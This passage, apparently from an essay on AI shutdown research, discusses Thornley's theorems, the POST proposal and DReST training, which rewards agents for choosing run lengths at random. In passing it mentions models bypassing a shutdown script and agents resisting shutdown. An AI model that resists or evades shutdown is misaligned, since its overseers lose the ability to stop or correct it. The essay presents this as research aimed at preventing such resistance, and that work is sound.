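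The theory led to a proposal that experiments probably wouldn't have, which is to reward a model for choosing at random how long it runs. A researcher who read transcripts of models bypassing a shutdown script would have an obvious reason to write clearer instructions or train on examples of compliance, but it is hard to see how the transcripts would suggest rewarding random choice.

### How far the proof led to the design

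On their own, the three theorems only rule out designs. They were an unusually good hint because there were few conditions and at least one had to be dropped. That narrowed the search far more than Rutherford's knowledge of the energy in the nucleus did. But the theorems didn't determine which condition to drop, and dropping Completeness still left endless kinds of incomplete preference to choose from. Thornley had to invent both POST and the reward used to train it.

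Once he had the idea, he could prove that an agent with these preferences would allow shutdown, given the further assumptions. This order fits Miller's view that the guess comes first and the deduction afterwards. But the deduction gives builders a reason to try the design as well as a way to reject it.

DReST is a tested rule for getting small agents and two modest language models to choose evenly between short and long runs. It also makes those language models less likely to give something up for a later shutdown, though not as unlikely as the theory requires. Nobody has yet shown that POST would survive the heavy training needed to produce an agent powerful enough to seriously resist shutdown, or that POST is easier to instil than good goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe how long an agent runs.
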